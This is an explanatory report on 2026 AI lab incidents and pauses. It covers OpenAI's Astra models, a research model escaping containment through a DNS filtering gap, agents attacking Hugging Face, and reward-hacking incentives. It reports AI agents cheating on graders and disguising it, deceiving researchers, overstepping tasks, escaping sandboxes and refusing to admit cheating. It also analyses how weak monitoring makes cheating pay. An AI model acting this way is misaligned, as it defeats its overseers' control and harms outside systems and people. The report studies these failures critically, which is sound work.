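OpenAI had a second reason to slow down in August. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given a broad goal. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

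Earlier that week Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which made sense if it wanted to find out whether the model was safe.

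On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model came out two days later, just under four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI had not published a release date before the delay, so outsiders cannot tell how late Astra was.

OpenAI reported a large improvement in behaviour. It used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack, to build traps that tested whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

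The extra weeks may not explain much of the improvement, because OpenAI attributes it to several long-running alignment projects. The result is also less reassuring because Astra did attack outside targets in the AI Security Institute's test.

### The second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

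The new monitoring worked, but the new way of stopping a run failed, since OpenAI's 30-minute rule should have ended the run much sooner.

The second pause was broader than the first, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to need further pauses as AI develops.

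Reports differ on when OpenAI announced this pause. Condon reported for the Associated Press on 26 September that the announcement came hours after OpenAI made other disclosures on Friday the 25th. Parekh dates it to that Saturday. But Nolan and Shao wrote in Fortune on Friday 16 October that OpenAI had announced a pause "over the weekend", which would normally mean 10 or 11 October.

They were probably describing the September pause. Their sentence also mentions the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI confirmed on Monday 28 September, and "over the weekend" would have been correct if they had drafted it that week. A further pause in October is possible, but announcing one would have been odd while the September pause was apparently still in force. OpenAI resumed training on 23 October, as Reuters reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*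 (2026). The second pause therefore lasted just under four weeks, about twice as long as the first.

OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped. It planned to start that run again with additional alignment improvements, so at least some of the computing power it had already used on the model was wasted.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI cancelled the release rather than delaying it, before any customer had used the model.

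Fortune gives "security concerns" as the reason, but other accounts are more specific. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

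"Alignment failures" is therefore the better description. Fortune's phrase is loose but not absurd, since an agent that opens applications without permission is a security problem for whoever owns them. But security flaws and alignment failures need different fixes. OpenAI can close a hole in a sandbox, but a model that deceives people needs more training, especially if customers will run it on their own accounts and files, outside OpenAI's sandboxes. According to Gangwar, people expected GPT-6.1 to improve mainly at handling tasks without human help, which is where this kind of behaviour would do the most harm.

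OpenAI shelved the model about two days after announcing the second pause. But the escape that led to the pause involved a research model, and the timing alone doesn't show that one decision led to the other.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and stricter requirements

Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The release alone does not show what OpenAI had changed since GPT-6.1. The most useful evidence would be both models' results on the same tests, particularly for deception and staying within an assigned task. Much better results for GPT-6.2 would suggest that the delay improved the model's behavior. If OpenAI mainly added monitoring around a similar model, customers got more protection but not a better-behaved agent.

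OpenAI resumed frontier training less than six weeks before the end of November. It may have done much of the work on GPT-6.2 before the pause, or repaired an existing model instead of training one from scratch.

On 18 November OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. GPT-6.1 is the clearest example, but the effect on customers was modest. They got a new Astra model in November instead of October, and OpenAI kept releasing smaller models in the meantime. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out about two days after the September escape, and GPT-6.1 Sol about a day after OpenAI shelved the larger version. A company can keep selling finished models while training is paused, so much of the commercial effect of a pause comes later.

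### Who decided that work could resume

| Step | What OpenAI required first | Who checked | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause, late July | Stronger isolation, attacks by testers on the research systems, wider monitoring | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Largest training run, restarted 28 August | Higher safety and security standards for its training environment | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI, with some outside testing | OpenAI |
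| Second pause, 26 September to 23 October | Confirmed fixes and more adversarial testing | OpenAI, using its own models as attackers | TechSpot, OpenAI |

METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack and tested one of the monitoring systems. Several outside groups tested Astra, though some had very little time. But OpenAI set the conditions for restarting a run and judged whether it had met them. Its August and September posts do not mention any outside body whose approval it needed.

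The checks may still have been strong. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new training environment. OpenAI lists their findings under headings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one), new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. But outsiders would find the decision to resume easier to trust if someone with no interest in the release date had confirmed the repairs.

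### What Anthropic and Google did

Anthropic also paused some training and told the public afterwards. It stopped work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. One was the UK institute's test, in which Claude Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorised actions. In February, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to such pauses, but this one was close to what it had once promised.

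Anthropic's repairs resembled OpenAI's. It cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Like OpenAI, it arranged for METR to review what had happened. Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, three months before it discovered its own break-ins. This was a real commercial sacrifice, and Anthropic made it without the pressure of a public rogue incident.

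In late September, while OpenAI was pausing training and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Parekh, citing Axios, notes that the model's system card disclosed attempts to escape its sandbox. The companies use different tests, so this doesn't establish that Anthropic accepted behaviour that OpenAI had refused to release. A rare escape attempt in a deliberately difficult test could be less worrying than frequent deception in ordinary work.

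Google is harder to place in this comparison because none of the incidents described so far involved one of its models. Meta did have an incident in August, when one of its models got through a misconfigured sandbox into another company's systems, according to Parekh.

### What the delays cost

The technical costs are the easiest to quantify. Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. The monitoring cost is probably more important because it recurs with every run.

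Astra's customers also faced some inconvenience. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for an attack and slow, pause or stop it, even if the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business is running Astra through its own software, the task stops, which could be expensive if an agent has been working unattended for hours. OpenAI also initially restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

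There is less evidence about lost customers or revenue. Nolan describes losing customers to a more capable competitor as a risk but does not report that it had happened, and OpenAI's August and September posts do not estimate lost sales. Measuring any loss would require weekly sales or usage figures for each lab. Even those would be hard to interpret for September, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released several models.

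The August delay does not seem to have hurt OpenAI's standing much. When Astra came out, the company presented itself as having overtaken Anthropic. Anthropic still sold shares to the public in November, despite a training pause and several disclosed break-ins. Both companies might have done even better without the interruptions, but neither obviously collapsed.

Slowing down also carried some legal and political risk. Sam Altman had backed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, and TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A lab that stopped on its own could therefore expect little protection from the federal government if a competitor took advantage.

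### How far the labs resisted release pressure

OpenAI cancelled a major model a few weeks before its planned release and stopped its most advanced training for almost a month. Whatever release pressure the company faced, it could resist it for weeks at a time, so competition does not leave a lab without a choice.

But OpenAI did all this after the Hugging Face attack had become public. A Senate investigation was under way by September, and many AI company staff were petitioning for a slower pace, so continuing as normal would also have had drawbacks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon welcomed the August pauses but wanted the labs to "do it proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything.

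There are two partial exceptions. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and released a safer version in June, before any of the summer's break-ins were public. OpenAI had already committed in its framework, first published in 2023, to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true, but Astra came so soon after the attack that nobody can tell how strictly OpenAI would have applied the rule otherwise. In both cases, the lab had also identified the danger before release and chosen to announce it.

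Unannounced decisions are much harder to study. Both labs revealed their summer pauses only once they were over or nearly over, so there may have been others they never mentioned. They may also have continued work after some warnings. In one known case, OpenAI's responders let a run continue in June after seeing the agents' message board. They may have misjudged the danger rather than given in to a deadline, and one decision by on-call staff is not much to generalise from. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that pacing needs to be "predictable" and "verifiable" across the frontier labs. Under such a system, outsiders could check whether a lab stops when a warning is still private.

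## Did haste and weak security cause the incidents?

After July, OpenAI and Anthropic showed they could stop and repair their systems. Whether the same care would have prevented the incidents depends on what caused them. If staff rushed the tests or lacked the security they needed, more time and money would have helped. If training had rewarded cheating, a lab with no deadline and a generous security budget could have produced much the same agents. Perhaps, too, no lab yet knows how to train this behaviour out of a capable agent.

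### How the July test graded cheating

Brad Knox and two coauthors looked at how OpenAI graded the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to Nolan and Shao, the three argued that an agent that couldn't solve a task had nothing to lose by cheating, because it got the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or got caught. Knox thought this was probably one of several reasons for the agents' behaviour.

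A short calculation shows how much the missing penalty matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it cheats undetected and 0 if it admits defeat, and loses *c* if the grader catches it. If its chance of escaping detection is *q*, cheating earns on average

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *c*

This beats admitting defeat whenever *q* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). If *c* is 0, any chance of getting away with it is enough, but if *c* is 3, the agent needs a better than 75% chance.

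The formula also gives the penalty a lab would need to make cheating a bad bet. If the grader catches half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed 1. If it catches a tenth, the penalty has to exceed 9, and if it catches a hundredth, 99. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, concludes from a similar analysis that when breaking a rule earns more than keeping it, even after penalties, training can lead an agent to treat the rule as an obstacle. More training may then make the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe.

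OpenAI, however, says its own scorer did not check how an agent got the flag, so it could not have caught this kind of cheating. Knox's description fits the published ExploitGym rules, which require agents to exploit the intended flaw. The agents had read those rules online and believed they applied to them. Under either set of rules, *c* was 0.

That also helps explain why the agents spent days trying to disguise their cheating. By their reasoning, a better disguise would raise their chance of passing, and a failed one would leave them no worse off than giving up.

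### What training had already rewarded

The July grades probably didn't teach the agents to cheat, because labs run evaluations to measure models rather than to train them. The habit must have started earlier, and OpenAI found signs of it in training.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. According to OpenAI's technical report, it found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it exactly and earned a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent changed the time by taking over the machine, and training rewarded this too. When OpenAI reviewed the training behind the research model, it found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had both become more common as training went on.

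Some of the tasks were impossible by accident. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, in an environment that blocked the internet. The agent worked on it for a long time, then tried and failed to get online through the internal package service. OpenAI writes that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of its training make it hard to guarantee that every task is solvable. Haste could well have contributed, since somebody has to check the tasks, but the technical report doesn't describe anyone skipping a check to save time.

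OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If admitting defeat earned 0.2 instead of 0 in the calculation, the chance of escaping detection above which cheating is worthwhile would rise from 0% to 20% with no penalty for cheating. With a penalty of 3, it would rise only from 75% to 80%.

Rewarding an agent for admitting defeat weakens its incentive to try. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task honestly gains 0.10 on average by trying if admitting defeat earns nothing, but only 0.08 if it earns 0.2. A lab that wants persistent agents would therefore prefer to reward defeat only when the agent correctly reports that the task is broken, which requires knowing which tasks are broken.

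### Anthropic's experiment with shortcuts

OpenAI looked back at training that had already happened, so its findings can't establish that the rewards caused the later behaviour. Anthropic tested this more directly. Its researchers trained a model on tasks with known loopholes that let it earn the reward without doing the intended work, then gave it new challenges. Nolan and Shao report that in later simulations the model was more willing to break rules to get a good grade. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get an answer key.

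This is fairly good evidence for the training explanation, because the researchers chose what to reward and then saw related behaviour in tasks that were new to the model. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, dates the study to August and likewise describes cheating in training leading to more serious misbehaviour.

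The size of the effect is harder to judge because Nolan and Shao give no rates. "More willing" could describe a rise from 1% to 3% or from 1% to 60%. They also don't mention a comparison model. The most useful one would be a model trained on the same tasks but penalized for using the loopholes, since any extra training can change a model. The loopholes were also deliberate. In ordinary training, a lab tries to find and close them, so the effect may be weaker there.

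*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) did include a comparison, testing two models before and after training that made them reward hackers. It measured how far each model favoured what it believed a grader wanted over what another authority wanted. Some tests involved harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in a program. Both models favoured the grader more after the training, but the change was much larger in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5. Such training therefore seems to make a model more inclined to seek a good grade in general, though by an amount that is hard to predict. If the measure holds up, a lab could also use it during training as an early warning.

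### Can labs train the behaviour out?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, doubts that anyone knows how to stop AI agents from going rogue. Similar behaviour has appeared at several companies, and in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he takes this as a sign that it is hard to eliminate and not one developer's mistake. He says the labs have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to get rid of it and "they still can't do it". If he is right, a lab with more time and money would have failed too.

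The incentive Hobbhahn described in August was then quite new. Until July, most of the cheating went unnoticed or spoiled a test score, and the labs had good commercial reasons to train agents that don't give up. A few weeks of strong incentive is too short to show what a lab can't do. Hobbhahn himself says the science is too immature to tell whether the behaviour is inevitable.

Later results suggest that labs can reduce cheating a great deal. In December, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often different models' agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios. In one, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. InternetUA also reports 4.1% for two Anthropic models,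 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

Gaps that wide would be unlikely if nobody knew how to reduce cheating. In July, AISI had published a study of five OpenAI and Anthropic models on hacking tasks, in which all five cheated. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. AISI thought the rate depended heavily on training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on the model's capability.

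Gray Swan's ranking is also hard to explain by haste alone. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Fortune singled out as the companies racing hardest, had the seven best-ranked models. They may have improved because of their own incidents. The comparison with Google is a little unfair, because Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models.

Even a low rate of cheating is a problem when labs run so many agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If 0.8% of 20,000 agents cheated, that would be 160 agents, and in July a single agent's message board drew in hundreds of others. The reasoning of Astra's predecessor, also called Astra, often included remarks that it was being tested, so scores like these may make models look somewhat better behaved than they are.

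Herbie Bradley, a researcher whose view ndurner relays in *The OpenAI "rogue AI" that wasn't*, is more optimistic than Hobbhahn. Bradley notes that labs already dealt with models that cheated on coding tests, and he expects them to patch each new form of reward hacking as it appears. OpenAI's experience partly supports him. It has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen, but some still get through as tasks become more complex. A patch also comes only after somebody has noticed the cheating, and that delay is much less tolerable when an agent has spent two days inside another company's servers than when the damage is a misleading test score.

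A lab also cannot rely on its agents to report what they did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models in AISI's study would not admit to cheating.

The computer scientist Cal Newport blames the basic design of these agents. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, he explains that a program called a harness prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats the process. Newport argues that a language model produces plausible text, and that a plausible plan can still be one no sensible engineer would follow. He contrasts this with systems such as Tesla's driving software, which plan in other ways and have never started projects of their own. His argument explains why these agents need close supervision, but it doesn't explain as well why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats nearly 80 times as often as GPT-6.2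 Astra, since both are language models running in this kind of loop.

### Would more time or money have prevented the incidents?

Neither METR nor OpenAI blamed a deadline in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR studied the agents' behaviour, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the company ran its own inquiry and repairs. OpenAI blamed problems in training and testing, missing safeguards and a weak response to early warnings. But a company reviewing itself has little reason to volunteer that it was in a hurry, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that haste played no part. A more useful question is what would have stopped the attack, and what that would have cost.

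One easy step was to remove the tasks that seemed impossible. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. METR also found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

Small experiments on another model support the same conclusion. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan gave a model called Beam a hacking exercise that it could solve within the rules, and Beam followed them in all five attempts. When Beam could finish only by leaving the permitted area, it left in four of five attempts. Five attempts at each version is very few, but the difference is large.

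OpenAI had a reason to keep the unsolved tasks, since a task that no earlier model could solve is a good test of whether a new one is more dangerous. Removing them would also not have fully solved the problem. Scientific American reports that in AISI's tests, some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended.

Better instructions would have been cheaper still. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. With the harness and standing instructions that customers' agents normally get, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it was under the plainer research setup. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but they are consistent with other evidence. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by agents, found that task framing, the tools allowed and the grader's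 behaviour all affect how often agents cheat. Labs turn off some safeguards during hacking tests to measure a model's full ability, but that doesn't seem to rule out telling the model plainly that other companies' servers are off limits.

A stronger sandbox would have cost more. OpenAI says it had tested this one and that the agents escaped by combining flaws nobody knew about. But the agents found those flaws within days. OpenAI could have first had the same models attack the sandbox under supervision, as it did before resuming training in October. This is the clearest case where extra time and computing power might have kept the agents in.

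Monitoring could at least have limited the damage. OpenAI had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run it on this test. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI refined the monitors it used in its investigation after learning what these agents had done. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection, because spotting bad behaviour in one transcript is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions. OpenAI's responders had also already let one alarm pass in June.

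The other incidents had different weak points. The answers in the last two columns are inferences from what the labs and investigators have reported.

| Incident (2026) | What went wrong | Could time or money have kept the agents in? | Could they have limited the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Unknown flaws in a shared service, no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Perhaps, by attacking the sandbox first | Probably, if staff had acted on the alarm |
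| Anthropic's break-ins, January to April | A misunderstanding with a supplier about internet access | Yes, with a simple connection check | Yes, because nobody noticed for months |
| AISI, July | Misconfigured prompts, no purpose-built monitoring | Not relevant, because AISI allowed internet access | Probably, because detection took three days |
| Meta, disclosed in August | A testing error that gave a model internet access | Probably | Not known |
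| OpenAI's research model, September | A gap in network filtering, a failed automatic shutdown | Apparently not | Partly, because the alarm worked |

Anthropic's cases best support the claim that carelessness caused the incidents. Checking whether a supposedly offline computer can reach the internet takes minutes, so assigning someone to check would have helped more than a bigger budget. The check would also have prevented the harm regardless of what Claude's training had rewarded.

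The September escape is the best evidence that money alone would not have prevented the incidents. A model got out even after the summer's pauses and repairs, though this time staff received an alert within minutes. Within the three weeks before the escape, researchers had correctly predicted in Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

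### Did the UK institute hurry?

AISI has no model to sell, so its incident in July shows that this kind of trouble can happen without commercial haste. The institute may still have been rushed for other reasons. Scientific American reports that some of its prompts were misconfigured and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. Such mistakes are common in rushed work, but the magazine does not mention a deadline, and AISI declined to be interviewed. Hobbhahn called the experiment reasonable practice, though he thought proper monitoring should have been running from the start.

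AISI had also seen a warning. Its study of cheating, published on 21 July, included a case in which a configuration error had made a task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems and set off a security alert. AISI tightened its security afterwards, but four days after publishing the study, it was running agents with open internet access and no dedicated monitoring. It is hard to blame this on ignorance of the risk or on competition.

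The incidents differed in other ways, but Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Fortune that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

### How the causes combine

Martin's explanation and the training explanation overlap more than they seem to. In the payoff calculation, weak monitoring raises *q*, the chance that cheating goes undetected. This gives an agent more time to do damage during a test, but it also lets the agent collect more rewards for cheating during training, so it learns to cheat more. A lab that saves money on monitoring its training could therefore have an incident later in a quite different test, even with a well-built sandbox.

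An agent that seldom tries to cheat also puts less strain on the sandbox, while a persistent one will keep looking until it finds any hole that exists. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it thinks the training to work with others may have led to the unauthorised message boards. This fits Breunig's point that competition can cause trouble through the abilities labs choose to train, even when they don't shorten any tests.

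In the Hugging Face attack, training best explains why the agents tried to cheat, and weak security best explains how far they got. Haste may have contributed to either problem, but it has the least direct evidence. More money would have helped most with security, although some of the missing steps would have cost almost nothing. Fixing the training takes time, because a lab has to find broken tasks and correct its graders, and even then it can't be sure it has found every problem.

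### The argument over "rogue"

Like Higgins, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the word "rogue". She told Scientific American that the developers built agents to find weaknesses in software and put them in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. She thinks calling this "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions that made it possible.

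Moody (2026) makes a similar complaint in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. In *Going rogue*, Ahmed (2026) quotes Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, who thinks such language makes the problem of control even harder. Ahmed also uses the researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" to describe how designers, sellers and users of AI can each blame somebody else.

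Seth said that in Anthropic's case the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That is close to the truth, since Anthropic had instructed Claude to attack and told it that it was offline. It is much less true of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published reasoning in which one agent called what it was doing "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Other agents read the same message board, described the activity as unethical and refused to join. The agents had broadly the same job, so the instructions alone don't explain why only some of them attacked.

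Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* defends the stronger language. It accepts that in some sense the AI only did what OpenAI told it to do, but argues that calling the attack anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. An instruction to solve a puzzle isn't permission to rob a stranger for the answer, and a system that treats it as permission is dangerous even if it has no desires of its own.

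The two sides disagree more about what to fix than about the facts. Mitchell's emphasis leads to running tests better and holding developers responsible, while Astral Codex Ten's leads to changing the models. The Hugging Face attack required both a model inclined to cheat and a failure to monitor it, and OpenAI was responsible for both. Martin concludes that people must answer for what agents do, because people create them and give them their tasks.
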